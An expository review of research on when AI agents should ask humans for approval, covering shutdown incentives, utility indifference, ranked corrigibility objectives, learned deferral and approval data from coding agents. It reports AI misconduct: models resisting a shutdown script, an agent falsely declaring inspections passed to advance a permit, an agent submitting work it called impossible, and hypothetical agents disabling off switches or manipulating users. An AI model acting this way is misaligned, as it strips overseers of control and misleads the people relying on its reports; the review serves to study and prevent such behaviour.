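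This result assumes she already knows that the robot asks only about hazards, but applies that knowledge one round late. It shows that a warning can be worth giving even when she will ignore it at first, but it doesn't show how she learns what the robot's questions mean. Telling her the rule would be quicker than letting her find out from accidents. The only alternative to asking that Tong compares is never asking, and the best mixture of asking and letting her learn from results is still unknown.

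### Saying what the overseer doesn't know

Experiments suggest that people infer something from the mere fact that an AI system has handed them a decision, though not always correctly. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had left all of these photographs unclassified because its confidence was too low. People were right 61.9% of the time when a message told them that the system had deferred to them, and 58.4% of the time without that message. The message gave no information about what was in the picture, but it may have led people to look harder.

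*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. An AI model estimated how likely each cause was. Wrong estimates lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 62% to 50%. Replacing them with the message "the model defers to you" restored part of the loss. But clinicians who saw this message left more conditions untreated than clinicians who worked without the model. They may have taken the message as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though each had confirmed beforehand that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

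A question therefore helps only if it gives the overseer information she lacks, and the safest way to do that is to state the information. Suppose the refund agent notices that forty payments on its list go to accounts opened last week, but doesn't know whether this is suspicious. The manager knows whether the shop ran a promotion last week that brought in new customers, but she hasn't seen when the accounts were opened. If the agent asks only "Approve 212 refunds?", she approves, because an average list is worth 1 and she has no other information about this one. If the agent mentions the forty new accounts, she can combine that with what she knows about the promotion, and she doesn't have to guess why it asked.

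### Choosing what the human sees

An agent that writes the question also chooses what to leave out, and it can have a reason to leave out a lot. Garber and colleagues give an example in which a human who doesn't treat a question as evidence of anything does worse when she sees more. One case is worth +2 or −3, and only the agent knows which. If she can recognise this case, she always refuses because it is bad on average, even if the agent asks only when it is good. If she can't tell it from a safer case, she approves both, and the agent switches itself off when there is danger. The average payoff is 1/3 when she can recognise the case and 1/2 when she can't, so the agent does better by keeping her from recognising it.

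*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) shows that even an assistant that shares a human's goals exactly can have reasons to interfere with what the human observes. One reason is to pass on what it knows. In the paper's example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. Its best option is to hide the versions that won't work, so that she picks one that does without needing to know that any were hidden.

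An assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what she wants. For example, a user is choosing between two computers without graphics chips, and the assistant makes one of them look as if it has one. Her choice shows whether she cares about graphics chips, which will help the assistant choose for her later.

The remaining reason is that the user makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A noisily rational user (β = 1) averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. She does worse with the manual because she chooses less carefully when it shows that little is at stake.

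Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that had private information about two of them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many products lost information that only she had. If the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm.

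The agent has no need to interfere if it and the human can tell each other everything without effort and the human makes no mistakes. Emmons and colleagues doubt this will often be true in practice, because reading takes effort and people and AI systems may misunderstand each other. The harder problem is that the overseer can't easily tell helpful omissions from harmful ones. A refund agent that leaves routine payments out of its summary to save the manager's time produces the same kind of summary as one that leaves out payments she would have refused. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. The refund agent could tell the manager how many payments its summary omits and let her open the full list.

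## Can deference be made a rule that outranks the task?

In most of the schemes so far, an agent defers because it expects the human's decision to improve the result. That reason disappears if the agent becomes certain and weakens if the agent thinks the human is careless. A designer could instead build deference in directly, either by making sure the agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown or by ranking deference above the task.

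### Paying the agent for being switched off

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. A clever system would first disable the explosives or stop the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. Armstrong's method adjusts the utility of outcomes in which the explosion happens and leaves the system's other goals unchanged, so the designer doesn't need to understand those goals.

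Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply this idea to a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function rewards the normal task (U_N) if they don't press the button and rewards shutting down (U_S) if they do.

The size of the reward for shutting down matters a great deal. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the refund agent and there is a 30% chance the manager will press the button. The agent can also disable the button or press it itself, with a penalty of 1 for either action.

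| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row. Soares and colleagues point out that if the reward is too large and the agent can't reach the button itself, it might even harm people deliberately to make them press it.

The value of carrying on changes as the agent works, so a fixed reward would soon be wrong. Utility indifference therefore adds a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

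f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first part of the correction gives the agent the utility it would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down.

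### Why the result is at best indifference

The correction also means the agent won't give up any utility to keep the button working. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes the control software for a building site's heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10 if the software includes a stop function and 10.1 if it doesn't, and that U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a shutdown order. Without the stop function, the correction is 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, so the agent expects 10.1 even if somebody presses the button. It leaves the function out because including it would yield only 10.

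The agent can also gain from having its button pressed after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction then credits the agent with 10 either way.

Carey and Everitt discuss a later variant, causal indifference, in which the agent plans for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, but ignores its own influence on which happens. Such an agent would include the stop function, but it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so she may not know when to press the button.

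An agent that is indifferent between approval and refusal has no incentive to ask (Δ is zero), so even a slight drawback to asking would make it act alone. Carey considers having the agent defer whenever it is indifferent, but it would then defer wherever shutdown was possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### Five objectives in order of rank

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a positive reason to wait for approval, along with four other objectives.

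| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| 2 | Keeping the switch usable | 0 if the move doesn't affect whether the switch works, otherwise down to −1 |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 |
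| 5 | The task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are meant to ensure that a lower-priority score matters only when options tie on every higher-priority score.

An example with two objectives shows how this works. Suppose the task has a weight of 1 and B is 20, because the worst refund batch is worth −20. Suppose also that the agent is certain its list is right, and that the manager rejects half of all lists at random.

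| Weight of deference | Pay at once | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 21 | −21 + 10 = −11 | 21 + 5 = 26 |

With a weight of 21, the agent asks even though it is certain and the manager's answers are worthless. By switching from acting to waiting, the agent gains twice the weight placed on deference and loses at most 2B on the task. Any weight above B is therefore enough to make it wait, whatever it believes about the list or the manager.

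Weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 on the five objectives would meet Nayebi's conditions if every harmful impact scored −1. If the agent can also register an impact as small as −0.01, the fourth weight must exceed 4,000, and the first three must be even larger.

Soares and colleagues warned against simply adding penalties for deception to an agent that would still gain by deceiving people, because it would look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition missed. Nayebi's truthfulness score has such a gap, because a true statement can still mislead. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether it would also block a misleading summary of ordinary refunds depends on which other goals the designer includes in the impact score.

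### What the ranking guarantees in one round

Nayebi proved that in a single-round game, the best policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then maximises task performance. This holds regardless of what the agent and the human each know and how often the human errs, so the agent would wait even in the File Deletion Game, where acting alone was sometimes the better plan.

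An agent with this guarantee will therefore always ask. Deference outranks the task, and the manager's time counts only as part of the task, so the agent will submit even the most trivial refund for approval.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves this with a human who approves everything, including an action worth less than stopping. Suppose the refund agent knows that its list is wrong and that the manager will approve it unread. In the off-switch game, the agent would switch itself off, which scores 0. With a deference weight of 21, asking scores 21 − 20 = 1 and switching itself off scores −21, so the agent asks, the manager approves, and the shop loses 20. The agent can include a truthful warning, but that only helps if the manager reads it.

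Nayebi also proves that the human does not lose on average if stopping is harmless on average and she stops every action that looks worse than stopping, given what she has seen. A tired manager doesn't meet the second condition.

### Learning errors and longer tasks

A real agent would have to learn these scores, and it would learn them imperfectly. With two objectives and a planner that makes no mistakes, Nayebi's bound on the probability of acting without approval is

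4 × (largest error in the learned total) / (2 × weight of deference − 2B).

With a weight of 21 and an error of up to 0.1, the bound is 0.4/2, or 20%. Raising the weight to 120 lowers the bound to 0.2%. However, a larger weight also magnifies any error in the deference score. If that score can be off by 0.01, the total can be off by 1.2 at a weight of 120, and the bound is 2.4%. With an error of that size in the score, no weight can bring the bound below 2%.

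The paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every case. The average error could be small even if the error in a rare case is large, for instance if the agent has learned to count an automatic approval as the manager's.

Over many steps, the penalty for skipping approval now must also exceed anything the agent could gain later by skipping it. The weights alone can ensure this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11. Nayebi calculates a looser limit, 1/3 at best, but this leaves out the requirement that the top three weights all exceed the fourth. To an agent with γ below 1/11, a reward two steps away is worth less than 1% of one now, so it could hardly plan a long task. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, or capping their size. But an equal cap on every step's reward also limits the penalty for skipping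 approval, so clipping this way can't work once γ reaches 1/2.

Learning errors weaken the guarantee further. With a γ of 1/12, the bound for ten steps multiplies the error by about 5.6 billion. The separate guarantee that the human benefits holds only if every safe step has the highest possible task value and there is no learning error. The results for long tasks therefore apply mainly to an agent that has learned its objectives perfectly.

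Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent. No program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program finishes running, and no general method can tell whether a program will finish. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter, so it would probably pass an agent that misbehaved one time in ten.

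Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version, but writes in the 2026 version that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### What does it mean to be in control?

Carey and Everitt give formal definitions of several properties that people might want from a deferential agent.

| Property | Definition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The agent shuts down whenever the human requests it | The manager orders a stop, and the agent and every helper program it started stop |
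| Shutdown instructability | The agent is obedient, ensures that the human requests shutdown when she should, and can be shut down without harm | The agent points out forty suspicious accounts, stops when told, and leaves no customer worse off |
| Shutdown alignment | The agent shuts down whenever the human would be better off, given what she has seen | The manager absent-mindedly tells the agent to continue with a bad list, and it stops anyway |
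| Non-obstruction | Even if the human's wishes changed, she would do at least as well as if the agent had shut down | The manager decides to end all refunds for a reason the agent could never have guessed, and they end |

Carey and Everitt call a human "vigilant" if she requests shutdown whenever she should. They require shutdown to be harmless because otherwise an agent could avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable.

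An agent can be shutdown aligned without leaving the human in control. For example, a chatbot could manipulate a user into saying the opposite of what she wants and then do the opposite of what she says. It would stop exactly when stopping is best for her, but if she wanted to be obeyed, it would fail her every time. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is non-obstructive, for every change of mind that leaves the human as vigilant as before, if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance.

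They also proved that an agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. It can work out the human's values from what it observes.
2. Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The agent knows everything relevant that the human has observed.

The first condition is striking because the agent originally deferred out of uncertainty about those values. An agent that meets all four conditions has little need for instructions, but meeting them still doesn't make it non-obstructive.

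Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises performance on the task subject to the three requirements of shutdown instructability, so it too puts control above the task. But whether the human is vigilant and whether shutdown does harm depend on what she values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could specify her values, they could just build an agent that pursued them. Obedience avoids this problem, but somebody still has to define shutdown, because an agent that runs an electricity network can't safely just switch itself off.

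### One small part that has to work

Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that would watch for shutdown commands and override anything else the agent does. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if its model of people's wishes is wrong.

Utility indifference is meant to meet the first of these requirements but can't meet the second, as the missing stop function shows. Carey thinks a system that meets both is feasible but doesn't construct one. Even a fully reliable off switch would have come too late to save PocketOS's database. To prevent that kind of accident, the module would have to hold certain actions until a person approved them, and someone would have to decide which actions to hold.

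### When should the rule apply?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. On this account, an agent should shut down on request in circumstances C, should not try to prevent such requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In debates about existential risk, C covers the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

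Thorstad doesn't think anyone has yet shown that this narrower problem is hard. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent's preference for carrying on could likewise depend on whether anyone has asked it to stop.

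Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models were solving maths problems when they learned that a script would soon shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. So stating a priority in ordinary words greatly reduced resistance but did not guarantee compliance. Thorstad adds that nothing catastrophic was at stake in this task.

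Thorstad is also concerned about the "safety tax", the performance lost to a safety measure. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends the game and then collects both available coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if pressing it led to a hundred coins. Nayebi's agent similarly loses performance whenever it asks a needless question.

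Limiting the rule to certain circumstances makes it interfere less with the task, but requires a way to recognise those circumstances. If the agent decides for itself whether its action would be catastrophic, the rule fails when it is most needed, because an agent with a sign error will judge a harmful action to be safe. If the rule depends on simple features, such as the size of a payment, it has the same weakness as a list of risky actions.

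Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are dangerous. Each question to the manager carries a penalty of 1, and the manager never makes a mistake. A narrow trigger for asking flags 9 of the dangerous payments and 50 harmless ones, while a broad trigger flags all 10 and 290 harmless ones.

| When the agent must ask | Questions | Total loss if a dangerous payment loses 100 | Total loss if it loses 1,000 |
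|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Narrow trigger | 59 | 159 | 1,059 |
| Broad trigger | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Always | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The narrow trigger leads to fewer needless questions, while the broad one prevents more harm. Ranking the rule above the task therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, because the designer still has to make it when deciding when the rule applies. But whenever the trigger works, the agent can't use its own confidence or its low opinion of the manager as a reason not to ask. The designer can also test the trigger on past payments before the agent starts work. The shop still bears the loss when the manager wrongly refuses a good payment, and even a perfect trigger is useless if the manager approves everything without reading it.

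## Can agents be trained to ask at the right moments?

Designers who write triggers by hand have to foresee which actions will be dangerous. They can instead have a program learn from examples or rewards which decisions to hand to a person.

### Learning to defer

Researchers worked on this problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, well before language models could use tools. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, like the one that determined which wildlife photographs an AI system left to people.

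A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Suppose a refund agent decides 80% of fraud cases and 75% of lost-parcel cases correctly, and its confidence matches these figures. The manager gets 95% of the fraud cases right, but only 60% of the lost-parcel cases. With a threshold of 78%, the agent keeps the fraud cases and sends her the lost-parcel cases. If the two kinds are equally common, 70% of the decisions are right. If the agent sent her the fraud cases and kept the lost-parcel cases instead, 85% would be right.

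Learning to defer, a method developed in the late 2010s, can find the better arrangement. The designers collect cases where they know both the correct answer and the person's answer. They train the program to choose among the usual categories and one extra option, "defer". It should defer when the person's expected loss plus the asking cost is lower than its own expected loss. This is the rule of asking when Δ exceeds the asking cost, except that the program uses the person's record to estimate how reliable she is on each case.

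The record may stop being accurate once the program is in use. If the program sends the manager all the hard cases, her work becomes harder than it was when the designers collected their data, and she may make more mistakes. The method also assumes a fixed set of categories, but an agent's next step can be almost anything it can put into words.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) dealt with open-ended actions by turning the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. Its method, KnowNo, sets the threshold with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The method applies, for example, when somebody tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

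1. Before the robot starts work, its designers collect 400 scenarios like the ones it will meet.
2. For each scenario, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The designers mark the correct option. The model then answers the multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the five options serve as scores.
3. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate, say 15%. For each scenario, they subtract the correct option's score from 1, so the result is large when the model gave the right answer little weight. They sort the 400 results from smallest to largest and take the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85. If that result is 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
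4. In the kitchen, the model scores the options for the new instruction, and the robot keeps those that score at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and the other three options 0.05 each, the two bowls remain.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. Here it asks which bowl she means.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of being among the lowest 341, in which case the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities lower the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

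For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest score that any correct step receives, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. Their method, KnowNo, needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of tasks and one answer in ten is wrong, the success rate could fall from 85% to 81%. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), points out that the guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases and that it is only "marginal", meaning that it holds on average. All the failures could therefore involve metal bowls. A kitchen fire and a wrongly chosen mug also count as one failure each, so a robot using KnowNo doesn't ask more readily when more is at stake. The method doesn't cover asking for permission either, so an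 agent using it wouldn't question an instruction to delete a thesis if the instruction had only one plausible meaning.

Later work has changed parts of the method. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as mainly a way to evaluate robots that ask for help, and adds a check on whether a proposed step is feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same kind of calibration to a model that handles images and text. Its scoring penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, which discourages guesses about what the user wants. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still presents KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when a system can't verify each action independently.

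### Rewarding completion, penalising harm

Designers can also train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. How often it learns to ask depends on what the reward includes.

In an example from Overman and Bayati, a user hosting a party from 8 p.m. wants an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The two risky steps are deciding which emails count as invitations and deciding when the guests' access should end, which the user didn't say. If the agent acts alone, the first step goes wrong with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.75, and each error carries a penalty of 40. Each question or review carries a penalty of 3. Finishing the task earns 30, and a more cautious partial completion earns 27. If the overseer reviews the guest list, the task has a 30% chance of stopping there, which earns 6.

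If the agent never asks, the expected reward is 30 − 0.80 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. If the agent asks and the overseer looks only at the two risky steps, and the task ends in partial completion unless it stops early, the expected reward is

0.3 × (6 − 6) + 0.7 × (27 − 12) = 10.5.

(The paper gives about 21, which does not fit its penalties for asking and reviewing.) The table shows the effect of leaving out parts of the reward.

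| What the reward includes | Never ask | Ask at the two risky steps | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, harm and effort | −32 | 10.5 | −18 |
| Completion only | 30 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Harm only | −62 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for completing tasks scores best by never asking, because a review can only delay or stop the task. If training instead penalizes only harm, asking at every step scores as well as asking only at the right ones, so training doesn't discourage needless questions. An agent that can't tell exactly which steps are risky then scores best by asking about all of them.

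Much current training is closer to the second row. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same on the usual tests as one that asked. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods often encourage agents to finish tasks on their own. Their alternative rewards an agent for increasing the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, so the agent should step aside when there is an important decision to make. This method increased a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a model fine-tuned on examples.

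### Lava on the path

Overman and Bayati's experiments use a reward that penalizes both harm and effort. In the first, a simulated agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt paths. The researchers then fixed its policy and put lava in three places on those paths. A control layer learned when to act and when to ask, while a second learner, playing the human, learned when to trust the agent and when to review its move. Both learners lost 50 points if the agent entered lava, 0.1 for each question, 0.1 for each review and 0.05 for every step. When the agent asked and the simulated human reviewed, the simulated human, which had no information about the goal, picked at random among the moves that didn't lead straight into lava.

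The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. Each player intervened about half the time at first and at 28.2% of steps by the end. The agent also learned to ask before the danger was immediate. At the third step of the route shown in the paper, going straight would have led to lava only later, but moving right opened a safe path.

An overseer who recognises danger but doesn't know how to do the task can therefore be enough, at least on this grid. Random corrections worked because the agent could still reach the goal from wherever they left it. A random change to a half-finished bank transfer would probably do more damage.

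In a second version, asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the agent alone, and looking carried a penalty of 0.5 for the human alone. They still avoided every violation, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human looked at only about 32%. So at no fewer than about 8% of steps, the agent asked but the human didn't look.

### Two language models learn when to ask and when to look

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a collection of test cases in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each case into a map of about ten states, usually including two risky ones, and set the probability and size of the harm. A Qwen3 language model with 30 billion parameters served as both the agent and the human, with a separate adapter (a small set of additional trainable weights) for each. Overman and Bayati trained the pair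 on 114 scenarios, tested it on the other 30, and report ten runs.

| | Before training | After training | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks at risky states | about 85% | 99.4% | 97.9–100% |
| Agent asks at safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% | 0–19.3% |
| Human oversees at risky states | about 85% | 99.8% | 98–100% |
| Human oversees at safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% | 0–7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. The largest change was the drop in needless questions. If each task had five safe steps, the trained agent would ask about one needless question every five tasks on average, but about one per task in the worst run.

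These numbers come from an easier problem than most real agents face. The prompt told the agent to ask if the task was ambiguous or the action could be risky, which helps explain why it asked at 85% of risky states before any training. The descriptions of risky states could also reveal what was missing. In the party example, the agent read "User said 'tonight starting 8PM' but no end time," whereas a real agent would have to notice the missing end time itself.

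The simulated human was also an ideal overseer in some ways. It never tired, and whenever it reviewed a question, the result was safe by design. Overman and Bayati say tests with real people are still needed. Training also relied on knowing which steps were risky and how much harm they could do, and in real work someone would have to supply that information.

The experiment also did not test how well the players escape the bad equilibrium in which the agent never asks and the human never looks, since both began by intervening in most of the risky states. The paper calls the ten runs "all 10 successful training runs", which leaves open whether others failed.

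### Would a single classifier do as well?

The two language models read nearly the same text and received the same reward. The agent should ask and the human should look only in risky states. A single classifier that sorts states into "risky" and "safe" could therefore guide both decisions and might do just as well, but Overman and Bayati didn't compare their method with one.

*PACT* (2026) trains classifiers of this kind for a household robot. A language model reads the robot's guesses about what a person wants, the person's profile, their past interactions, the time and the number of questions left for the day, then outputs "Ask" or "NoAsk". The training labels depend on whether the robot's choice would have been good enough without asking. The robot can't exceed its daily limit on questions, even when the classifier outputs "Ask".

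Overman and Bayati give two reasons for using two learners. The first is that the Oversight Game also models when more autonomy is safe, however the agent was trained. The second is that the players may need different policies if their rewards differ. The second gridworld test supports the second reason, because the agent asked more often than the human looked. The language-model experiment doesn't, because both players received the same penalties. A classifier would have been a useful comparison there. Training two players could also help with real people, because a manager may look less carefully if the agent asks too often, and a classifier trained on fixed labels wouldn't take that into account.

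### Training an agent to notice what is missing

Trinh and colleagues tested agents on less explicit gaps. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers such gaps only as it works. It can ask a simulated human, played by a language model, for help. The model supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

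The benchmark measures both kinds of error. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, so it is low if the agent asks too little. Precision is the share of its questions that are about a gap, so it is low if the agent asks needlessly. The combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that needs 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%.

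The results for the database tasks are below. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

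GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but nearly two thirds of its questions were off target. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. None of the four models solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. But the newer GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4.

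Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. In a task with four gaps, asking about a new one therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of doing so. If the people overseeing the agent are busy, its designer would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

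After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model had higher recall and precision on 30 new tasks than the untrained model, and it solved a larger share of them. The reward included nothing for solving the task, but the model couldn't solve these tasks without the missing facts. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task did.

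Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, but both sets of tasks were built the same way and used the same simulated human. Every task also had at least three gaps, so the results don't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when its instructions were complete. The questions were about missing facts, and an agent that asks for those well may still fail to ask for permission.

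### Judging an action and carrying it out

The models in Pochampally's benchmark, which does cover permission, judged an action somebody else had proposed. When Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The models could ask in both settings, but in the tasks they had to come up with the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Pochampally can't say which of the differences caused the drop.

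This is a reason to be cautious about Overman and Bayati's results, because their models also chose between acting and asking after reading a description of the step. A model that answers "ask" there might not stop to ask in the middle of a task. The model's choice can also depend heavily on the format of the question. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

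Agents may also skip a required approval when a user is in a hurry. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, with a language model playing a user who pressed them to take risks. In one scenario, an agent handling a building permit looked up the records and found that a fire inspection was outstanding and that a supervisor hadn't confirmed the closure. After the user urged it to keep things moving, it stated that all inspections had passed and moved the permit to its final stage.

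On average, a judging model rated 47.1% of the episodes unsafe. For most types of risk, the rate was lower when the instructions stressed the limits of the agent's authority than when they told it that it was trusted to work independently. But an agent that asked about everything could score very well, because the score counts only unsafe behaviour. Jia and colleagues therefore examined separately whether the safer agents were also less useful.

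## How do people and agents share decisions in practice?

Even when an agent asks at the right moments, the outcome depends on how the person responds. Most public data on this comes from programming agents, especially Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

### What users do with the requests

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they accepted 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic may not have measured the two rates in the same way, so the increase doesn't establish that users became less careful.

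A high approval rate can also come from careful review. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who never errs will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic suspects users of carelessness partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. But plans leave more room for differences of taste, so users would probably reject them more often even if they read everything with equal care.

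Users' settings are clearer evidence that many would rather not be asked. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they covered almost anything, for instance every command that runs a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

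To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic planted them in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode, a setting in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, judged the same commands.

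The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The full breakdown can be calculated from the number of cases in which they disagreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

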